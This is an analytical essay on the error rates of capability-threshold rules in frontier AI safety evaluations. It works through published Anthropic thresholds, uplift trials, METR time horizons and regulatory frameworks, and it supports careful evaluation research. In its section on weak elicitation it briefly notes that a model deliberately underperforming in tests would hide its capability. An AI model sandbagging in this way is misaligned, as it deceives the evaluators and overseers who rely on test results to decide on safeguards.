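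The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires the two abilities. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither incident involved concealment. If a model with ordinary coding access could cause harm on that scale by accident or design, even a perfect stealth test would have the wrong quantity on its horizontal axis.

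Some of their demands would be hard for any test to meet. They note that conventional safety-critical systems typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and demonstrating that would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. They worked part-time for three months with little access to DeepMind, could not tell whether the company had used the case for a real release decision, and set out to show that the system was unsafe. They presented the gaps as typical of the field. DeepMind had itself listed the possibility that its tests were too specific, so the distinction between the narrow and broad claims does not depend on a hostile reading.

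An operating characteristic curve cannot show this weakness. Suppose two models are equally dangerous in the real world, but one solves 50% of the proxy tasks and the other, whose skills lie elsewhere, solves 25%. The 67-task test with a cut of 27 misses the first about 4% of the time and the second more than 99% of the time, and both figures are correct points on the curve. To learn where dangerous models fall on the axis, evaluators have to run reference models, or human experts with the real skill, on the same tasks. DeepMind's human baselines were a step toward this.

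### Weak elicitation

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform at its best, through instructions, tools, extra training or more attempts. A measured success rate depends on both the model and the elicitation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* adds that it also depends on the scoring rule and the threat model.

If the evaluators elicit less than a determined user could, the curve shifts to the right when plotted against the success rate that user could achieve. Suppose their set-up achieves 70% of the user's success rate. A model that would solve half the tasks for the user, and so sits exactly at a 50% threshold, solves only 35% in the test. The 268-task plan with a cut of 121, designed to miss such a model 5% of the time, instead misses it more than 99.9% of the time. The shorter 67-task test with a cut of 27 misses it 78% of the time. The larger test does worse because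 it measures the wrong rate more precisely, so a developer that responds to doubts about elicitation by adding tasks makes a miss more likely.

A model that deliberately underperforms in tests shifts the curve in the same way, and possibly much further. This is partly why the reviewers of DeepMind's case treated its results as lower bounds on capability.

Hand grading can measure the grader's error rates, but there is no comparable check for the elicitation gap, because nobody can observe the best performance anyone will ever get from a model. Evaluators can only find that a new method beats the old one. A developer could still state how large a gap it allows for and build that into the rule. If it assumes that its set-up captures at least 70% of what a user could achieve, it should treat a 50% threshold as 35% in the test and set its guard band below that. This allowance causes more false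 alarms, which gives the developer a reason to improve its elicitation and publish evidence of how small the gap has become.

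## Published AI threshold rules drawn as curves

Most of the AI rules so far have been invented examples. Developers also publish real ones, and some give enough detail to draw the crossing curve. Drawing it requires the number of tasks or participants, the cut score, and a rough idea of how much the results vary.

### A majority of 45 tasks

One of the rules in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 is almost a textbook sampling plan. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python software projects, with a program that checks whether the model's fix works. Anthropic took the 45 valid tasks estimated to take an engineer more than an hour and required a pass rate above 50%, averaged over 10 trials. The rule tested for the "checkpoint", the lowest of Anthropic's three thresholds for autonomous work, at which a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person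 2 to 8 hours. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 tasks, just short of the required rate.

Half of 45 is 22.5, so a model has to solve at least 23 tasks to cross the threshold. The second column below models the test as one attempt at each of 45 independent tasks. The third models ten attempts at each of the same tasks, assuming for simplicity that they are equally hard. The last shows a stricter version of the rule with one attempt per task.

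| True success rate | One attempt each, cut at 23 | Ten attempts each, same 45 tasks | One attempt each, cut at 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 16% |
| 40% | 9% | under 0.1% | 67% |
| 45% | 25% | 1.5% | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 48% | 96% |
| 55% | 75% | 98% | 99% |
| 60% | 91% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Because Anthropic set the cutoff at the threshold, a model exactly at 50% gets the verdict "crossed" about half the time in either version. Ten attempts per task make the curve much steeper for these 45 tasks, but the checkpoint concerns software work in general. In the mixed population of the previous section, ten attempts reduce the standard error to 1.4 points for the 45 tasks themselves, but only from 7.5 points to 6.1 for the wider population.

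A score of 21 is weak evidence that the model was below the checkpoint. With one attempt per task, a model with a true success rate of 50% would have a 38% chance of solving 21 or fewer tasks, and a model with a true rate of 60% would have a 5% chance.

A developer who wants less than a 5% chance of missing a model at 50% would have to declare the checkpoint crossed at 17 solved tasks. That cut misses such a model in 3.6% of tests, while a cut of 18 would miss it in 6.8%. With a cut of 17, however, a model at 40% triggers the rule two times in three (last column), and the false-alarm rate falls to 5% only for models that solve about a quarter of such tasks. With ten attempts per task and the mixed population, the cut could rise to an average of about 18. Opus 4.5 would have crossed under either version.

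In this case a missed crossing would have done little harm. Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 security standard, the third of its graded levels of protection, by the checkpoint, and it released Opus 4.5 with ASL-3 protections anyway. The rule mattered more as a sign that the test would soon stop being useful.

Setting the cutoff at the threshold also does little harm when the score is far from it. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic asked 33 questions about biological weapons and set the threshold at matching or beating experts on more than 80% of them, which means at least 27. A model with a true rate of 80% would reach 27 half the time. But Opus 4 beat the experts on only 17, and a model with a true rate of 80% would score that low about once in 4,400 tests, so chance is very unlikely to have changed the verdict. Anthropic considered the test unreliable,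 however, because people had graded the answers.

### When the score is one input

The highest threshold that Anthropic seriously considered for Opus 4.5 in this area was the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher. To test whether it could rule this out, Anthropic used a suite of research tasks based on training materials and scaled-down versions of its own projects. The score was an average with partial credit, weighted by each task's quality and how well it covered important research skills. A score below 0.6, a line Anthropic described as conservative, would rule the threshold out, and a higher score would require closer scrutiny. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604.

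The model scored 0.604 against a threshold of 0.6, a margin almost certainly smaller than the noise. If the suite's average had a standard error of 5 points, a model with a true average of 0.604 would score above 0.6 in only 53% of tests. Raising that to 90% would require a standard error of about 0.3 points, or some 6,400 tasks if scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. A score of 0.596 would have been almost the same evidence but would have counted as a rule-out.

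Anthropic then judged that the model had *not* crossed the threshold. This did not break the rule, because reaching the line only meant that the suite could no longer rule the threshold out. But it does mean that the suite's curve is not the curve of the decision. If evaluators examine a flagged model further and may still clear it, then

P(declared crossed) = P(flagged) × P(judged crossed, given flagged).

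The second factor can only lower the curve. If the suite flags 95% of models that have reached the threshold, and the later review recognises 60% of those flagged, the whole procedure catches 57%. A developer that published only the 95% figure would make its procedure look far more protective than it is.

Anthropic's review of Opus 4.5 included a survey with its own numerical rule. Eighteen members of its technical staff, mostly among the heaviest users of its coding tool, each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research work. Anthropic would rule out the model having reached the threshold if fewer than half thought it could completely replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. None thought it could replace a junior researcher. The median estimate was a gain of 100%, or twofold, and the mean was 220%.

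The first question is a sampling plan with n = 18 and c = 8, in which a "yes" counts as a defect. If a model had reached the threshold and each participant had an even chance of recognising this after two hours, the question would still clear the model 41% of the time. If each participant had only a one-in-four chance, it would clear the model 98% of the time. The rule therefore protects poorly against a model whose abilities are hard to see in a short trial.

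None of the 18 participants said "yes", a much stronger result than the rule required. If they judged independently, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar staff who would have said "yes" is 15%. Independence is doubtful, though, because they were colleagues who used the same tools and may have compared notes. They also worked for the company whose model they were judging. Still, their unanimous answer seems better evidence about this threshold than the suite's score, since the job includes weeks of self-directed work that the suite's tasks did not cover.

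Judgement can also make a procedure stricter. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 even though the model's result in one important trial was on the acceptable side of the threshold.

### Uplift trials

That result came from an *uplift trial*, an experiment that compares how well people do a dangerous or difficult task with and without a model's help. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the uplift was at most 2.8 times, and thought an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times.

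Anthropic gave both groups' averages as plus or minus 13 points. If this is the standard deviation among participants, which is the most favourable plausible reading, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6. A model with a true uplift of 2.8 would produce a result of 2.53 or lower about 29% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. A guard band below 2.8 would have required the same conclusion, but Anthropic had not set one in advance.

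The upper line, an uplift of 5, could not have been crossed. The control average was 25%, so even perfect plans from every assisted participant would have given an uplift of 4, and the crossing curve is zero everywhere. Anthropic also gave an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. Drawing the curve before the trial would have revealed this.

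For Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran a harder trial to test a higher threshold, which was substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Experts with PhD-level knowledge wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic registered two signals in advance: an uplift above 2 in the average score, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. Participants with Opus 4.5 had an uplift of 1.97 and 5.8 critical failures, so the model narrowly missed the first signal and also missed the second.

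Anthropic did not publish error rates for this rule. If uplift varied by chance as much as in the Opus 4 trial, under the reading above, keeping the chance of missing a true uplift of 2 to 5% would require a cutoff of about 1.5. Opus 4.5 would have crossed that cutoff, as would Opus 4, which had an uplift of 1.82 in its own version of this trial. Having two signals helps somewhat, since a model exactly on both lines would trigger at least one of them 50% to 75% of the time, depending on how closely the two measures agree.

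The ratio also depends on the control group. In the Opus 4.5 trial, everyone had four days instead of two, and the control group's average rose from roughly 0.27 to 0.34. Measured against the earlier control group, the same assisted score of 0.668 would have been an uplift of 2.4. That comparison is unfair because the assisted participants had more time too, but it shows that a developer can change what "2×" means by changing the deadline, even if the cutoff stays the same.

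Anthropic called its lines highly conservative because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. It also noted that being able to write a protocol may be weak evidence of being able to carry one out. Still, it described its conclusion that the model was below this threshold as less clear than it would like, and an operating characteristic curve supports that description.

#### A trial in a real laboratory

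*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of practical laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to only the internet. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three.

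This was not evidence of uplift, but the trial was unlikely to find any unless the uplift was large. The table gives the trial's chance of finding a statistically significant benefit if 6.6% of people succeed without a model, using the trial's own one-sided Fisher's exact test at the usual 5% level.

| True effect of the models on the completion rate | Chance that the trial detects a benefit |
|---|---|
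| None | 2% |
| Doubles it | 29% |
| Triples it | 73% |
| Quadruples it | 94% |

If the models had doubled the number of novices who could complete the work, the trial would have missed the effect seven times in ten. Hong and colleagues, who called the trial underpowered, reported power of 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. The exact test gives about 24% and 59%, so their calculation probably used a different test or significance level.

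The design was reasonable when the researchers chose it. They expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed, and about 75 people in each group would detect that difference 90% of the time. But the work turned out to be much harder, and with a base rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling 90% of the time would take about 350 people in each group. A trial's curve thus depends on a base rate that nobody knows until the trial is over. Researchers can limit this problem by running a larger pilot or by continuing the trial until enough participants have succeeded.

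In the trial's other results, people with the models got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Of those with the models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks and was fitted after the results were in estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A rule that clears a model only if this whole interval lies below the threshold would clear these models at a threshold of 3 but not at 2. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warned against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

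The usual conventions for trials make the problem worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, a tenth of the customary 5%. This sensibly guards against reporting effects that do not exist, but in a test for dangerous uplift it protects the developer, because the novice trial's chance of detecting a tripling would fall from 73% to about 40%. The paper also warns that a weak design can miss a real effect, and it prefers estimates with confidence intervals to a verdict alone. An evaluator who follows that advice can report the largest uplift still compatible with the data, which is more useful to a regulator than "no significant difference."

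### A rule on time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models, expresses capability as a *time horizon*. This is the length of the tasks a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. A developer might naturally write a rule on this scale, such as "the threshold is crossed if the estimated horizon is above eight hours". The numbers below are invented to show how such a rule would behave.

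Suppose the evaluators estimate a horizon of 14 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Intervals for horizons are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and this one implies a standard error of s = (ln 40 − ln 5)/3.92, or 0.53. If estimates always have that error, the crossing curve is

P(crossed) = Φ( (ln h − ln 8) / 0.53 ),

where h is the model's true horizon in hours. A model at 4 hours triggers the rule about 10% of the time, one at 6 hours 29%, one at 8 hours 50%, one at 12 hours 78% and one at 16 hours 90%.

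To have at most a 5% chance of missing a model whose true horizon is eight hours, the developer would have to declare the threshold crossed at an estimate of 3.3 hours. If horizons doubled every four months, a typical model would reach that estimate about five months before its horizon reached eight hours. The early declaration could give the developer useful time to prepare safeguards, or it could cause an unwelcome delay. If the developer instead declared a crossing only when the whole interval lay above eight hours, it would need an estimate of about 23 hours. It would then flag a model with a true horizon of 16 hours, twice the threshold, only 26% of the time.

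The interval widens as the model's horizon grows beyond the task lengths. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks at each of five lengths (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours), and the odds of success halve each time the length doubles. A model with a horizon of h hours then solves a task of t hours with probability h/(h + t), and each task contributes h·t/(h + t)² to the statistical information about ln h.

| True horizon | Failures expected in 100 tasks | Typical 95% interval |
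|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 36 | 5 to 13 hours |
| 32 hours | 15 | 18 to 57 hours |
| 128 hours | 4 or 5 | 49 to 336 hours |

For the last model, the estimate rests on four or five failures, and one flawed task could change it noticeably.

These intervals also assume that the evaluators know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, but they have to estimate this from the same results. Suppose a model solves 80% of the 16-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. If its odds of success halve each time task length doubles, its 50% horizon is 64 hours. If they fall to a quarter with each doubling, it is 32 hours. Almost all the evidence for choosing between the two comes from failures on shorter tasks, and a strong model has few of those. Running the same tasks more often would not show what happens beyond 16 hours.

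A suite can be too easy to test one threshold and still work for a lower one. This one would almost certainly identify a model at 128 hours as above eight hours, but it would be almost useless for testing a threshold of 100 hours.

### How developers decide in 2026

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that recent leading models had passed the highest pass mark on every automated research task except one. Those pass marks correspond to up to 40 hours of human work. The exception is writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where the pass mark is 90% of the complex test cases. Sonnet 5 passed 76.1%, and the stronger Claude Mythos 5 passed 85.3%. Anthropic no longer considers these tasks critical to its decisions on the threshold.

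Anthropic now asks two other questions: whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of capability progress, and whether the model is close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Most recently, it answered no to both for Mythos 5. Sonnet 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation, so Anthropic cleared it as well, without a new staff survey.

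A rule about the pace of progress also has a crossing curve, and requiring the pace to be "sustained" lowers it. Suppose a developer measures the pace each quarter with an error of about 20% and requires two consecutive quarters above double the old pace. If the true pace is exactly double, each quarter has a 50% chance of passing, and two given quarters both pass 25% of the time. At 2.5 times the old pace, they both pass 75% of the time. Requiring a second quarter guards against a false alarm from one lucky quarter, but it delays the verdict when delay may matter most. Anthropic published no such probabilities with its two questions.

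Clearing a model because a stronger one has already passed is reasonable, provided that the earlier verdict was right. Clearing it because it scores about the same as a weaker predecessor is much less safe. On a set of "creative biology" questions, Anthropic treated a score on par with the previous model's as weak evidence that Opus 4 had not reached a higher biological threshold. The average scores were 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 0.45 for Opus 4, 0.488 for Opus 4.1 and 0.524 for Opus 4.5. If the margins Anthropic printed for the first two are 95% intervals, a test at the 5% level would detect a true step of 0.04 only about 15% of the time. The steps are small, but they add up to more than a quarter of the starting score. By Opus 4.5, Anthropic warned that gradual change on this test could mask an important threshold crossing, and it did not use the result as a strong reason to clear the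 model.

Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has reached the threshold for known biological weapons, so it treats Sonnet 5 as though it has and applies the corresponding safeguards. The decision therefore no longer depends on a test. Some factories follow the same all-or-none policy with doubtful suppliers. This policy eliminates the risk of a missed crossing but accepts the risk of a false alarm.

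Anthropic's rules have drawn most of the criticism here because Anthropic publishes numbers that others can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity.

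OpenAI had one of the more precise thresholds. AI self-improvement would reach the critical level if a generation's worth of progress took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The threshold does not specify how OpenAI would measure a generation or how often the measurement would be wrong. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice than its score suggests. Several companies have also changed their policies since.

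None of the rules described in this section came with a published false-alarm or missed-crossing rate.

### What the rules ask for

In the United States, the relevant guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, a set of preliminary good practices for automated benchmark tests, and invited comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for the technical staff who run evaluations. Better reporting of scores would provide much of the information needed to draw a curve, such as the number of tasks and the spread of the results. But even a correct margin of error on a score would not give the threshold rule's error rates.

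Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. As Stelling and colleagues describe these requirements, neither includes stating the error rates of a threshold rule.

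The Californian law may even discourage developers from stating error rates. A regulator could check a promise to miss no more than 5% of models at a stated capability level, and punish a company for breaking it, but could not do the same with a promise to watch for "meaningful uplift". If fines depend on what developers choose to write, probably none will state error rates unless regulators require all of them to.

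### Should developers publish their curves?

Drawing these curves would take developers little work. The calculations in this section used only a few published numbers and the binomial formula, and developers have better data than outsiders do. Drawing the curve before the test would have shown that 45 tasks could not separate a model at 40% from one at 50%, and that nobody could reach an uplift of 5 in the Opus 4 trial.

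Published curves would also let outsiders compare rules that sound alike. The rule "above half of the hard tasks" gives a very different level of protection with a cut of 23 than with a cut of 17. The curves would also show when a company had quietly loosened its cut score. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and that outsiders struggled to tell this apart from legitimate revision.

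A published curve has to match the decision it supports. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out, a developer that published only its power to detect a difference between two models would understate what a clean result shows about one of them. A developer could also overstate its evidence by publishing a steep curve for its 45 fixed tasks when its threshold concerns software work in general.

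The main objection to drawing these curves is that it comes too late. Curves are easiest to draw for tests with clear right answers, and leading models now pass most of those tests. In late 2025, Anthropic expected that models would soon solve every short, well-defined task that a human expert can, and that evaluators would have to rely more on expert judgement. It also stopped expecting its research tests to settle cases near the threshold. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, as if each had crossed the threshold. If the developer adds the safeguards whatever the score, the test's error rate no longer matters much.

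This objection holds for thresholds whose safeguards are already in place, where a published curve would mostly be a formality. It is much weaker for thresholds that would still trigger burdensome measures, such as the one for novel biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 had not crossed that threshold, partly because the model's automated results were comparable to those of a model Anthropic had already cleared. Someone still has to decide whether that conclusion is safe enough, which depends partly on the chance of a missed crossing.

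When a developer replaces a test with expert judgement, the decision still has error rates, but they are unknown. The developer could try to measure them by showing a panel of experts several unlabelled models of different strengths and counting how often each expert says that a model could do a researcher's job. This would show how often the panel raises false alarms and whether its members agree. Measuring how often the panel misses a model that has reached the threshold is harder, because it requires an example with the threshold capability. For the threshold of replacing a junior researcher, the developer could include junior researchers who answer through the same interface, although their speed might give them away. For a state weapons programme, there is no comparable example that anyone could safely use.
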